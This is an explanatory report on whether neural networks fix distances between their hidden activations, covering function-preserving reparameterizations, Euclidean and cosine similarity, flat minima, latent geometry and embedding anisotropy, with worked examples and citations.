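# Do neural networks fix a distance between their own hidden activations?

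## What does it mean to say that a network fixes a distance between its activations?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer between the input and the output produces a list of numbers, called the hidden activation for that input. A list of d numbers marks a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers naturally describe activations as near or far apart, and they use these distances to argue about what the network has learned. But computing an output from an activation usually involves no distances, and one can often change the distances a good deal without changing any output. It is therefore unclear whether a trained network fixes the distance between two of its activations or whether the person measuring it does.

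### A hidden layer with two numbers

A network with a single hidden layer has all the parts needed here. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) writes it as f(x) = Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). Hidden unit j multiplies the input x by its incoming weights wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ and applies a nonlinear function σ. The activation is the list of these results, one per unit. The output is their sum after each is multiplied by its readout weight aⱼ. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

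Suppose the hidden layer has two units, and three inputs A, B and C produce the activations (3, 4), (4, 3) and (3, 6). With readout weights 2 and 1, the outputs are 2×3 + 4 = 10 for A, 11 for B and 12 for C. The network handles one input at a time, so no step of the calculation compares A with B. An observer works out any distance between them afterwards from their activations.

### Distances and the metric matrix

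The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. It is √2, about 1.41, from A to B and 2 from A to C, so B is A's nearest neighbor. The other common measure, cosine similarity, is the inner product of two activations (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 0.96 for A and B and 0.98 for A and C, which makes C the closer of the two. The two measures therefore disagree about which point is closer to A, even though the network hasn't changed.

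Both measures depend on a choice of inner product that is not visible in the usual formulas. Let v be the difference between two activations. Its squared length is v·Gv, where G, the metric matrix, is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero v a positive length. If G is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, v·Gv is the sum of the squares of v's entries, which gives Euclidean distance. If the diagonal entries are 4 and 1 instead, differences on the first unit count double. The distance from A to B becomes √5, about 2.24, while the distance from A to C stays at 2, so C is now A's nearest neighbor. Cosine similarity also depends on G. For two vectors u and w, it is u·Gw divided by the product of their lengths under G. Anyone who reports a Euclidean distance has therefore chosen the identity matrix as G, even if they didn't notice making a choice.

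With more than a few inputs, researchers collect all the comparisons in a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per input. Theiss and colleagues use the table of inner products. For A, B and C its rows are (25, 24, 33), (24, 25, 30) and (33, 30, 45). The diagonal holds the squared lengths, and the Euclidean distances can be computed from the entries. For example, the squared distance from A to B is 25 + 25 − 2×24 = 2. Each entry is a sum of contributions from the hidden units. The 24 for A and B is 3×4 from the first unit plus 4×3 from the second, so changing the scale of one unit rescales its contribution to every entry. Doubling the first unit's activity turns that 24 into 60.

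### Rotations, stretches and invariance

To determine which of these numbers are properties of the network, we need a way to describe changes that might not matter. A transformation group is a set of changes that includes the reverse of each change and the result of doing any two in a row. Rotations of the plane about a fixed point form a group, since two rotations in a row give another rotation and every rotation has a reverse. A quantity is invariant under a group if no transformation in the group changes its value.

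A quarter turn sends each activation (p, q) to (−q, p). A stretch that doubles the first number sends (p, q) to (2p, q). They affect the example as follows.

| Pair | Distance | After a quarter turn | After the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| A and C | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B and C | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.61 |

The last column repeats the distances under the metric matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal. This follows from a general rule in Cain (2026), *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. Multiplying all activations by an invertible matrix D and then measuring Euclidean distances gives the same result as leaving the activations unchanged and measuring with G = DᵀD.

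*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, lists the common groups of transformations and what each preserves. Rotations and reflections, together called orthogonal transformations and written O(d), preserve all Euclidean distances and angles. Scaling every number by the same factor preserves angles and multiplies all distances by that factor. The group GL(d) of all invertible linear transformations, which can stretch, shear and rotate, in general preserves neither distances nor angles.

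*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) tests this contrast in ten training runs on a parity task, using a hidden layer of 32 units and adjusting the output weights to keep the outputs the same. Rotating the layer left every statistic of the training path unchanged to numerical precision. Rescaling each unit by its own factor, between 0.5 and 2, changed the path's tortuosity (roughly its length relative to the distance between its ends) by 2.4% on average. That change is small, but so were the rescalings, and a statistic pooled over a whole layer can hide larger changes in the distances between individual pairs of inputs.

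Calling a quantity invariant without naming the group of transformations can mislead. According to *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), the distance between two activations divided by the length of one of them does not change when the whole layer is rescaled uniformly, but the raw distance does. In the example, the distance from A to B divided by the length of A is 0.28, and it stays 0.28 if both units double. If only the first unit doubles, this ratio rises to 0.31 while the ratio for A and C falls from 0.40 to 0.28, so A's nearest neighbor changes from B to C.

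### Who relies on raw distances

Distances between activations are most familiar from search over embeddings. An embedding is an activation that represents a piece of text or an image, and a search system returns the stored items whose embeddings are closest to the query's, very often by cosine similarity. Researchers also use these distances to compare whole networks. Klabunde and colleagues cite studies of how networks change during training, how width and depth affect them, and which models to combine in an ensemble.

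One standard method neuroscientists and psychologists use to compare networks with brains is representational similarity analysis. As *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes it, the analyst computes a table of dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs for each system and then correlates the tables. The result doesn't depend on the order of the units, which is arbitrary, but it does depend on their scale. Theiss and colleagues point out that inferences from such comparisons assume that the geometry of the activations reflects the computation, and they construct networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices.

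Researchers in interpretability, which tries to work out how a network produces its outputs, routinely use cosines between directions as evidence. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) review several such studies, including one of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory in language models by discarding stored vectors that have a high cosine similarity to others. They do not dispute that the method works, but they object that its explanation rests on angles and lengths that can change while the model's behavior stays the same. The most ambitious use of similarities is in the philosophy of mind, where some propose that the similarities among a machine's activations are its quality space, an ordering of experienced qualities such as colors by how alike they are.

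Good results are enough to justify a search engine's choice of distance, wherever that distance comes from. But to claim that two inputs are similar for the network itself, we need a distance that comes from the network.

### Three tests for a privileged metric

There is no established definition of what it means for a network to fix a metric. This report uses the three tests below to make the question precise, though other tests could also be reasonable. A metric that passes all three counts as privileged.

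The metric survives only if it gives the same distance between two inputs in every functionally equivalent version of the network. Function-preserving reparameterization produces these versions by changing the weights in a way that alters the activations but not the output for any input (some papers call this "gauge freedom"). In the example, doubling the first unit and cutting its readout weight from 2 to 1 still gives outputs of 10, 11 and 12. Yao and colleagues justify the test on the grounds that a quantity such a change can alter is a property of the particular weights, so two networks that compute the same function may differ in it.

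No metric matrix fixed in advance can pass this test if the equivalent versions include all of GL(d). Yao and colleagues give a short proof. GL(d) includes multiplying every activation by a nonzero constant c, which multiplies every inner product by c². An inner product that stays the same for all c must be zero everywhere. To pass the test, G therefore has to be computed from something in the network that changes along with the activations.

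How strict the test is depends on what counts as a version of the same network. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, allow any invertible linear transformation of a layer, because the next step can begin by undoing it, and they conclude that the Euclidean inner product provides no canonical geometry. But unless the next step is a linear layer that can absorb the inverse, the rewritten network contains an operation that the original architecture lacks. Yao and colleagues require invariance only under the transformations that the architecture itself realizes. That is the better standard for a question about a given kind of network, and it makes the answer depend on the architecture.

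One might also reject the test outright, because training produces one particular set of weights, and the distances in that network are facts about it even if other weights would have worked equally well. Yao and colleagues accept this, but hold that such facts describe the weights together with the procedure that produced them. To generalize, researchers must then show that the geometry is stable across random starting points and training runs, which they rarely do.

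Uniqueness requires that few rival metrics also survive. Mahalanobis distance, which is Euclidean distance after whitening, fails this requirement. Whitening is a linear rescaling that gives the activations equal variance in every direction. The distance's metric matrix is the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the units vary together across a set of inputs. If an invertible matrix T transforms the activations, a difference v becomes Tv and Σ becomes TΣTᵀ. The factors of T cancel in the squared distance v·Σ⁻¹v, so no transformation in GL(d), the group of invertible linear transformations, changes the distance.

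The distance also depends on which inputs are used to compute Σ. With only A, B and C, all three distances are equal, as they are for any three points that do not lie on a line. Adding a fourth input with activation (6, 0) makes the distance 1.23 from A to B and 2.77 from A to C. If the fourth activation is (3, 0) instead, those distances are 2.33 and 0.93. The weights are the same in both cases, but A's nearest neighbor changes from B to C.

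Even if the training data are the natural set of inputs, there are other ways to define a distance. Hu and colleagues describe activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and with those directions as the columns of a matrix M they propose the metric matrix (MMᵀ)⁻¹. If the directions transform along with the activations, distances under this metric also stay the same. The metric matches the Mahalanobis metric, up to an overall factor, when the coefficients of the directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which isn't guaranteed. The dictionary may also depend on the choice of coordinates, because methods for learning one usually minimize a Euclidean reconstruction error. Yao and colleagues note that only distance-preserving changes leave that error unchanged, so learning a new dictionary from a stretched copy of the network might give different directions.

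A metric can also arrange concepts neatly without being one that the network fixes. The causal inner product, another non-Euclidean proposal, was supported by the finding that concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal (at right angles) under it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that later work weakened this evidence by showing that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces.

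A network uses a metric only if its later computation or its learning depends on that metric. In the two-unit example, the readout multiplies and adds without using the covariance of the activations. Learning counts because two networks with the same outputs may respond differently to further training. Klabunde and colleagues report a similar argument from Kornblith and colleagues, who object to treating all invertible linear transformations as harmless because these transformations can change how a network trains.

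Yao and colleagues propose a distance for attention, the operation that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses to weigh one position in a text against another. The attention score is the inner product of a query vector q and a key vector k. The squared distance between two keys is (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂), where the metric matrix Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries that actually occur. This equals the mean squared change in the score when one key replaces the other, so the distance directly measures an effect on the computation. It also does not change under the reparameterizations that attention allows. But because Ω depends on the queries, a different collection of texts can give a different distance between the same two keys.

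## How can distances between activations change while the network's behavior stays the same?

The simplest method is to change one step of the calculation and have the next step undo the change. Suppose a layer produces the activation h and the next step multiplies it by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix D, we can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹. The next step then computes WD⁻¹Dh, which equals Wh because D⁻¹ undoes D, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before. Doubling a unit's activity and halving its readout weight is the special case in which D is diagonal, with 2 for that unit and 1 for all the others.

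### Three inputs before and after

Suppose a layer has two units and the readout W = (1, 1), and three inputs produce the activations p = (1, 1), q = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1). The outputs are 2, 1 and 1. Multiplying the activations by the diagonal matrix D = diag(4, 1/2) gives (4, 0.5), (4, 0) and (0, 0.5). If the readout also changes to WD⁻¹ = (1/4, 2), the output for p is 4/4 + 2×0.5 = 2, and q and r still give 1 each. But p, which was at distance 1 from both q and r, is now 0.5 from q and 4 from r. Its cosine similarity was about 0.71 with each, and is now about 0.99 with q and 0.12 with r.

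| Pair | Distance before | Distance after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| p and r | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| q and r | 1.41 | 4.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At first, p is equally close to q and r by either measure. After the change, it is eight times as far from r as from q. If D had 1/2 and 4 on its diagonal instead, p would be eight times as far from q as from r, and the three outputs would still be the same.

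The change turns a difference v between two activations into Dv, whose squared length is (Dv)·(Dv) = v·DᵀDv, where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns swapped. The new distances are therefore the distances between the original activations under the metric matrix G = DᵀD. In the example, G has 16 and 1/4 on its diagonal, so p − r = (1, 0) has squared length 16 and length 4, and p − q = (0, 1) has squared length 1/4 and length 0.5.

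The rule also holds in reverse, because every metric matrix G can be written as DᵀD for some invertible D. If a layer permits every D, then any metric matrix an analyst picks gives the ordinary Euclidean distances in some other version of the network with the same outputs. For three inputs, a suitable D can send p − q and p − r to any two vectors that don't lie on one line, so the three distances can take any values that form a triangle. In a layer of d units, the same freedom extends to as many as d + 1 inputs, as long as their activations are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). With more inputs, the distances constrain one another, because G has only d(d + 1)/2 free entries.

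So far we have assumed that h becomes Dh, but the earlier weights have to produce that change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows how they can in a network with two linear layers, which computes W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Multiplying W₁ and b₁ on the left by an invertible matrix D turns the hidden activation h into Dh, and multiplying W₂ on the right by D⁻¹ keeps the output the same for every x.

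Most networks apply a nonlinear function between the two layers, so D must give the same result whether it is applied before or after that function. The matrix in the example meets this condition for ReLU, because max(4z, 0) is the same as 4 max(z, 0). To apply it, one multiplies the first unit's incoming weights and constant by 4 and the second unit's by 1/2. A rotation generally doesn't meet the condition, so which changes are possible in a real network depends on its architecture. Besides rescaling units, Theiss and colleagues duplicate units and add groups of units whose contributions cancel.

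Engineers make such edits for unrelated reasons. Some methods for quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, first even out the ranges of the weights in adjacent layers. Some methods for shrinking a network rotate its activations before deleting rows and columns of its weight matrices. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that the rescaling and rotation preserve the network's function, and that later measurements depend on the coordinates they produce.

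Kim's own tests use gradients, which measure how the loss responds to each weight, rather than distances, but the problem is the same. In one sentiment classifier, ranking the attention heads by gradient size gave different orders for two versions with identical predictions. Removing the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each version left one with 94.84% accuracy and the other with 50.92%. That was the largest gap in 14 such tests, so it shows only that a gap this large is possible.

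### How much changes in trained networks

How much the distances change depends on D and on how the activations are spread out. In a single-author preprint from March 2026, Cain measured the change in two small image classifiers. Cain multiplied the activations just before each network's final linear layer by an invertible D and replaced that layer's weights W with WD⁻¹.

Cain trained the first network, which had two layers, on Digits, a small collection of handwritten numerals. No prediction changed, and no output score moved by more than about 0.000015, which is rounding error. But the cosine similarity between the hidden activations for two test images changed by 0.13 on average.

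Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbors by cosine similarity before and after the change, and compared the lists using Jaccard overlap, the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.72, which suggests that a typical image kept about eight of its ten neighbors. Two lists of ten that share eight images have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67, and two that share nine have 9/11, or 0.82. Cain's estimate that roughly 28% of the neighbors changed is therefore probably too high.

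Cain's other network was a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs in ten classes. It reached 68% test accuracy after five passes through the training data. Cosines changed by only 0.05 on average, yet the overlap was again 0.72. This is likely because many neighbors are almost equally similar to an image, so a small shift can reorder them.

Cain then varied the strength of the distortion on this network, measured by the ratio of D's largest stretch to its smallest. At a ratio of 1, D is a rotation or reflection, possibly with a uniform rescaling, and every cosine stays the same. At a ratio of 20, the average change in cosine was 0.08, the overlap fell to 0.63, and 37% of images had a different nearest neighbor.

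Whitening activations before comparing them also multiplies them by an invertible matrix, and it can distort distances substantially. In the Digits network, the variances of the activations along different directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6. To equalize them, whitening has to stretch some directions about 49 times as much as others (the square root of 36.6/0.015). That ratio is larger than the 8 in the p, q, r example and the 20 that changed a third of the nearest neighbors in the CIFAR-10 network.

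Cain's study covers only one layer in each of two small models, and it applies D after the activation instead of having the earlier weights produce Dh. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* partly addresses both limits. In three large image classifiers (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet), it multiplies every unit by its own random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusts the surrounding weights to compensate. It repeats this 50 times for each network on 25,000 images.

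The rescaled copies gave the same outputs as the original networks. Representational similarity analysis scores between each network and its copies were 0.84 for ResNet-152, 0.91 for DenseNet-121 and 0.96 for GoogLeNet, where 1 would mean that all pairs of images kept their order by distance. Centered kernel alignment, another common score, was between 0.90 and 0.94 for the copies and only 0.36 to 0.54 for two different architectures, so a rescaled copy is still much more similar to its original than to another network. A wider range of random scaling factors would give a larger change.

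A ratio of distances can change less than the distances themselves. In the rescaling test in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, the length of the training path fell by about 5% and the distance between its two ends fell by about 7%, but tortuosity, which is the path length divided by that distance, rose by only 2.4%.

### Is this only a change of coordinates?

One could object that the distances haven't really changed. If someone stretches a map, a reader who stretches the scale bar too will still get the right distances. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) gives the corresponding rule. When an invertible matrix D transforms the vectors, the metric matrix G has to become D⁻ᵀGD⁻¹, where D⁻ᵀ is the transpose of D⁻¹. Every inner product, and so every distance, then keeps its value.

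In the example, G starts as the identity, so transforming it along with the activations gives a metric with 1/16 and 4 on its diagonal. Under this metric, the difference between p and r, (4, 0), has squared length 16/16 = 1. The difference between p and q, (0, 0.5), has squared length 4×0.25 = 1. So p is again equally close to q and r.

This arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the identity matrix belongs to the original network. An analyst who had only the stretched network, with readout (1/4, 2), would find nothing in it to suggest a metric matrix with 1/16 and 4 on the diagonal. They would probably start from the identity too, and would find distances of 0.5 and 4. Applying the same rule in reverse preserves those distances in the original network, where the metric matrix then has 16 and 1/4 on its diagonal. Both choices are consistent under every change of coordinates, but they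 give different answers about whether p is closer to q than to r.

The rule therefore translates a metric from one version of the network to another, but it doesn't determine which metric to start with. Kristiadi and colleagues make much the same point about weights. Any metric is invariant if transformed properly, so invariance alone is no reason to prefer one metric over another. They add that the same geometry applies to latent spaces, the activation spaces of generative models.

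Training produced the original network, not the stretched one. Whether that is a reason to prefer the original distances depends on what training does, and that requires separate evidence.

### An earlier dispute about flat minima

Researchers had a similar argument about weights in 2017. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error, and ends near a minimum. According to a popular hypothesis, networks do better on new data when that minimum is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected that you can change the flatness of a ReLU network's minimum by multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and the next layer's by 1/α. The network still computes the same function, so it performs the same on new data.

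A network with two weights shows this. Its hidden unit computes max(ax, 0), its output multiplies that by b, and it trains on the single input x = 1 with target 1, so the loss near the minimum is (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 define the same function, and both have zero loss. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. At any minimum of this loss it equals 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for the first pair of weights and about 200 for the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, there are other minima that compute the same function and have arbitrarily large curvature.

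They did not deny that, among networks found by standard training, those that perform well on new data tend to lie at flatter minima. They concluded that flatness cannot explain this unless one also specifies how the network is parameterized. The conclusion about activations is limited in the same way, since distances between them may still predict something useful in networks produced by ordinary training.

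*On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) also raises the change-of-coordinates objection, arguing that Dinh and colleagues should have measured the flatness of each version in its own space, not both in one fixed space. Kristiadi and colleagues make this precise by multiplying the Hessian by the inverse of the metric matrix. If the metric is the identity at a = b = 1 and is transformed along with the parameters to a = 10, b = 0.1, its diagonal entries become 1/100 and 100, and the largest curvature is again 4.

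But in this example both pairs of weights are points in the same space, and using the identity at both still gives 4 and 200. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish a reparametrization, which connects two spaces, from a symmetry, which moves the weights within one space. Their invariance result covers reparametrizations, and they leave symmetries for future work. To get 4 at both points, someone has to choose the identity at a = b = 1 and not at a = 10, b = 0.1, the same choice that the activations leave open.

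### Changes that bend the space

Dinh and colleagues also considered applying any invertible map to the weights, including nonlinear ones. Activations can be changed this way too, if the later computation is flexible enough to undo the map. Let φ be an invertible map and F everything the network does after the hidden layer. If we replace h with φ(h), and F with a computation that first applies φ⁻¹ and then F, the output stays the same because F(φ⁻¹(φ(h))) = F(h).

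A nonlinear map can change relations between activations that no matrix can change. Take the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The second is halfway between the other two, and stays halfway under any matrix D. Let φ send (a, b) to (a, b + a²). The activations become (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), so the second is now 1.41 from the first and 3.16 from the third. If the later computation subtracts the square of the first number from the second before adding the two, the outputs are still 0, 1 and 2.

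This freedom matters most when a whole network follows the layer, because a single linear readout cannot subtract a square. This is the case in generative models such as variational autoencoders, which describe each data point by a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and use a neural network called a decoder to turn the list back into data. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024) states the construction for these models, which replaces the latents z with φ(z) and the decoder f with f∘φ⁻¹ (apply φ⁻¹, then f). This leaves the model's probability density over the data unchanged if φ preserves volumes, as the map in the example does. Other invertible maps also work if the assumed distribution of the latents changes with them.

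In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (2025), Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues consider two models that define the same distribution over the data. They prove that if the decoders are smooth, never send two latents to the same point and cover the same set of outputs, then a smooth invertible map connects the two models' latents. The map applies one model's decoder and then the inverse of the other's. For general decoders, this leaves Euclidean distances between latents undetermined, and Syrota and colleagues argue that fixing them would require a decoder with no curvature. In probabilistic principal component analysis, where the decoder is linear and the latents follow a standard normal distribution, the map can only rotate or reflect the latents, which preserves Euclidean distances.

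They also trained the same kind of model several times on gene-activity data from cells. The clusters of cells looked alike each time, but the Euclidean distances between cell types changed considerably. Retrained models don't compute exactly the same function, so some of that variation may come from real differences in what the models learned about the data rather than from a different φ.

Their remedy is to measure the length of a path between two latents after the decoder has turned it into data. Once someone has chosen a distance on the data, this length is the same for every equivalent model. They also point out that it is easy to find a distance that is unchanged by every invertible map, such as setting the distance between any two different points to 1, but this gives almost no information about which points are alike.

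## Is cosine similarity any safer than Euclidean distance?

Cosine similarity ignores length, so uniformly rescaling the activations changes every Euclidean distance but no cosine. The cosines stay the same even if each activation is multiplied by its own positive number, say 3 for one input and 10 for another.

But unequal stretching changes cosines as well as distances, as it did for p, q and r. The only matrices that preserve all cosines are rotations and reflections, with or without uniform rescaling. If a layer permits any other matrix, its cosines depend on the particular weights, just as its Euclidean distances do.

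Cosine similarity is less safe than Euclidean distance when the same vector is added to every activation. A later linear layer can absorb this shift by adjusting the constant it adds. The shift cancels in each difference, so Euclidean distances stay the same, but cosines change. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both raises it to about 0.995, while the distance between them stays at 1.41.

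Ignoring length is also an assumption about what matters. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) points out that training with cosine assumes that length is irrelevant to the task, whereas an inner product lets the model use it. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) scores how far a language model's activations move from token to token and layer to layer, and uses the score to predict whether the answer is correct. Length mattered in the Qwen3 models, where replacing Euclidean distance with cosine made the predictions much worse. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cosine was sometimes as good or better.

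### A recommender system with arbitrary cosines

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied unequal stretching in matrix factorization, a standard method for recommending items such as films. They used a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its data are a table X, with a row for each user and a column for each item, that records which items each user has chosen. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B are learned matrices with a row for each item and k columns. Each row of B is an item's embedding. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items the user has chosen. The model's score for a user and an item is the inner product of their embeddings.

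Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large numbers, weighted by λ. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties. Writing ‖M‖² for the sum of the squared entries of M, the two training objectives are:

- Product penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- Separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, for any diagonal matrix D with positive entries, leaves ABᵀ unchanged because D and D⁻¹ cancel. The objective with the product penalty depends on A and B only through ABᵀ, so its value doesn't change either, and nothing in training favors one D over another. Applying the same rotation or reflection to A and B also leaves it unchanged. Any invertible matrix is a product of a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection, so the objective is unchanged when A becomes AG and B becomes BG⁻ᵀ for any G in GL(k).

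With separate penalties, D changes the objective. Suppose the squared entries in one column of XA sum to 1, and so do those in the matching column of B. Together they add 2 to the penalty. Doubling the column of XA and halving the column of B raises this to 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. The penalty is smallest when the two columns are equally large, which rules out every D except the identity. The solution can still be rotated or reflected, but that doesn't affect cosines.

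The product penalty does not uniquely determine the item embeddings. Suppose there are six users and two items, and four users have taken both items, one has taken only the first and one only the second. With λ = 1 and k = 2, the best ABᵀ has 0.7 on its diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere, so a user who has taken only the first item gets a score of 0.7 for that item and 0.2 for the other. Each row of this table lists item embeddings that give exactly these scores when paired with a suitable A.

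| Embedding of item 1 | Embedding of item 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.00 |
| (0.67, 0.50) | (0.67, −0.50) | 0.29 |
| (0.64, 0.35) | (0.64, −0.35) | 0.53 |

Other choices of D give any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

The first row is a small version of the oddest case in the paper. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the item embeddings perpendicular unit vectors, so any two different items have a cosine of 0, no matter how often people take them together. Another choice of D gives nonzero cosines between items and makes the cosines between users equal to those between the raw rows of X. Both choices give identical recommendations.

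Since real recommenders use far fewer dimensions than items, Steck and colleagues also ran a simulation with k = 50. They generated 20,000 users and 1,000 items, assigned the items at random to five clusters, and gave each user preferences among the clusters, so they knew the true similarities. They trained the model with each penalty and plotted the cosines between items, using three different rescalings for the product penalty. The four plots looked very different, even though Steck and colleagues had avoided extreme rescalings. They compared the plots by eye and did not score how well each one recovered the clusters.

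The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect the same problem or a worse one in deep networks, where regularization (penalties and similar methods used in training) can differ between layers, but they did not test this. Cain's experiments changed the cosines in nonlinear networks, but they don't show that both versions satisfy the training objective equally well, as happens with the product penalty.

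### Does training at unit length solve the problem?

Steck and colleagues suggest some remedies, including training the model on cosine similarity itself. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, argues that this is the main lesson of their result. He says that cosine itself is fine, and that the problem is applying it to embeddings that training did not constrain to unit length.

For vectors of length 1, one minus the cosine is half the squared Euclidean distance. Perpendicular unit vectors, for example, have a cosine of 0 and a squared distance of 2. The two measures therefore rank neighbors in the same order, so neither is safer. Bouhsine notes that scaling vectors to unit length after training does not help, because the result still depends on D. The constraint has to apply during training. He argues that no D other than the identity can then keep every item embedding at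 unit length, which removes the freedom to choose D.

His proof has a gap. Rescaling the entries of a vector can increase one squared entry and decrease another by the same amount, which keeps the length at 1. Suppose that every item embedding is (±0.71, ±0.71), and that we multiply the first entries by 1.22 and the second by 0.71. The squared entries become 0.75 and 0.25, which still sum to 1, but the cosine between (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) rises from 0 to 0.5.

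With a diagonal D and many varied items, such a coincidence is unlikely. But ABᵀ stays the same when any invertible matrix is applied to the items' embeddings, as long as the users' embeddings absorb the inverse change. Bouhsine's constrained problem permits this because it leaves the users' embeddings free. Requiring an item to keep unit length puts one condition on the metric matrix G, which has k(k + 1)/2 free entries. For k = 50, G has 1,275 free entries, so the simulation's 1,000 unit-length items would not be enough to fix it. Constraining 20,000 users as well would normally give more than enough conditions.

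Sentence encoders, which turn a text into an embedding for search, have a more direct safeguard. They usually train with a contrastive loss, which is lower when matching texts have a high similarity and other pairs have a low one. If a single network embeds both texts and the loss uses their cosine, stretching the embeddings changes the cosines, and no later weights can undo the stretch, so the loss changes too. In this setting Bouhsine's conclusion is right, and cosine also passes the test of use, since training depends on it. But the metric is fixed because a designer wrote cosine into the loss, and choosing a different similarity would have produced a different geometry.

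The argument does not extend to hidden layers, because a language model is trained to predict the next token and its loss never compares the activations of two inputs by cosine. Bouhsine concedes this for deep networks. He says normalization and regularization implicitly set a different scaling in each layer, and rescaling the activations to unit length afterwards cannot undo it.

A unique cosine can still be uninformative. With separate penalties, the two items in the example have a single cosine for each λ, but its value changes with λ even though the six users stay the same. It is close to 0.5 when λ is tiny and 0.67 when λ is 0.5. When λ is 1, it is exactly 1 because the penalty removes the dimension that distinguishes the items. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique solution gives the best similarities.

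The numerical value of a cosine can mislead even in encoders built for it. A derivation in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) implies that the average cosine among n unit vectors cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1). For a large collection, this bound is practically 0, and well-spread embeddings should come close to it. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.70 between random pairs of texts in E5-large, a widely used text encoder. A cosine of 0.7 in that model therefore doesn't indicate that two texts are related, although a higher cosine than another pair's may still indicate that they are.

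### When a few dimensions dominate

High cosines between unrelated inputs are common in language models. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) took random words from different sentences and compared their activations in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If the activations pointed equally in all directions, the average cosine would be 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the activations as lying in a narrow cone, and this unevenness is usually called anisotropy. One therefore cannot interpret a cosine without a baseline, since 0.95 is low when random pairs average 0.99.

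*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) traced the cone to a few dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension adds to the average cosine between random tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, another early language model, a single dimension out of 768 contributed about 99% of that average. That dimension's mean value in the final layer was 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

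A large value that all inputs share is enough to give unrelated activations a high cosine. For example, adding a third entry of 10 to (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises their cosine from 0 to 0.99. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why certain tokens in image models have high cosines across unrelated images.

Such a constant raises all cosines together and may not change which pair ranks highest. A dimension with a large variance is a bigger problem because it also determines the ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by removing the dimension that contributed most and measuring how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained under 5% of the variance in the old ones, compared with 99.8% in word2vec, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector. Removing one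 dimension from that BERT layer therefore almost completely changes which tokens look alike. The same analysis with Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions.

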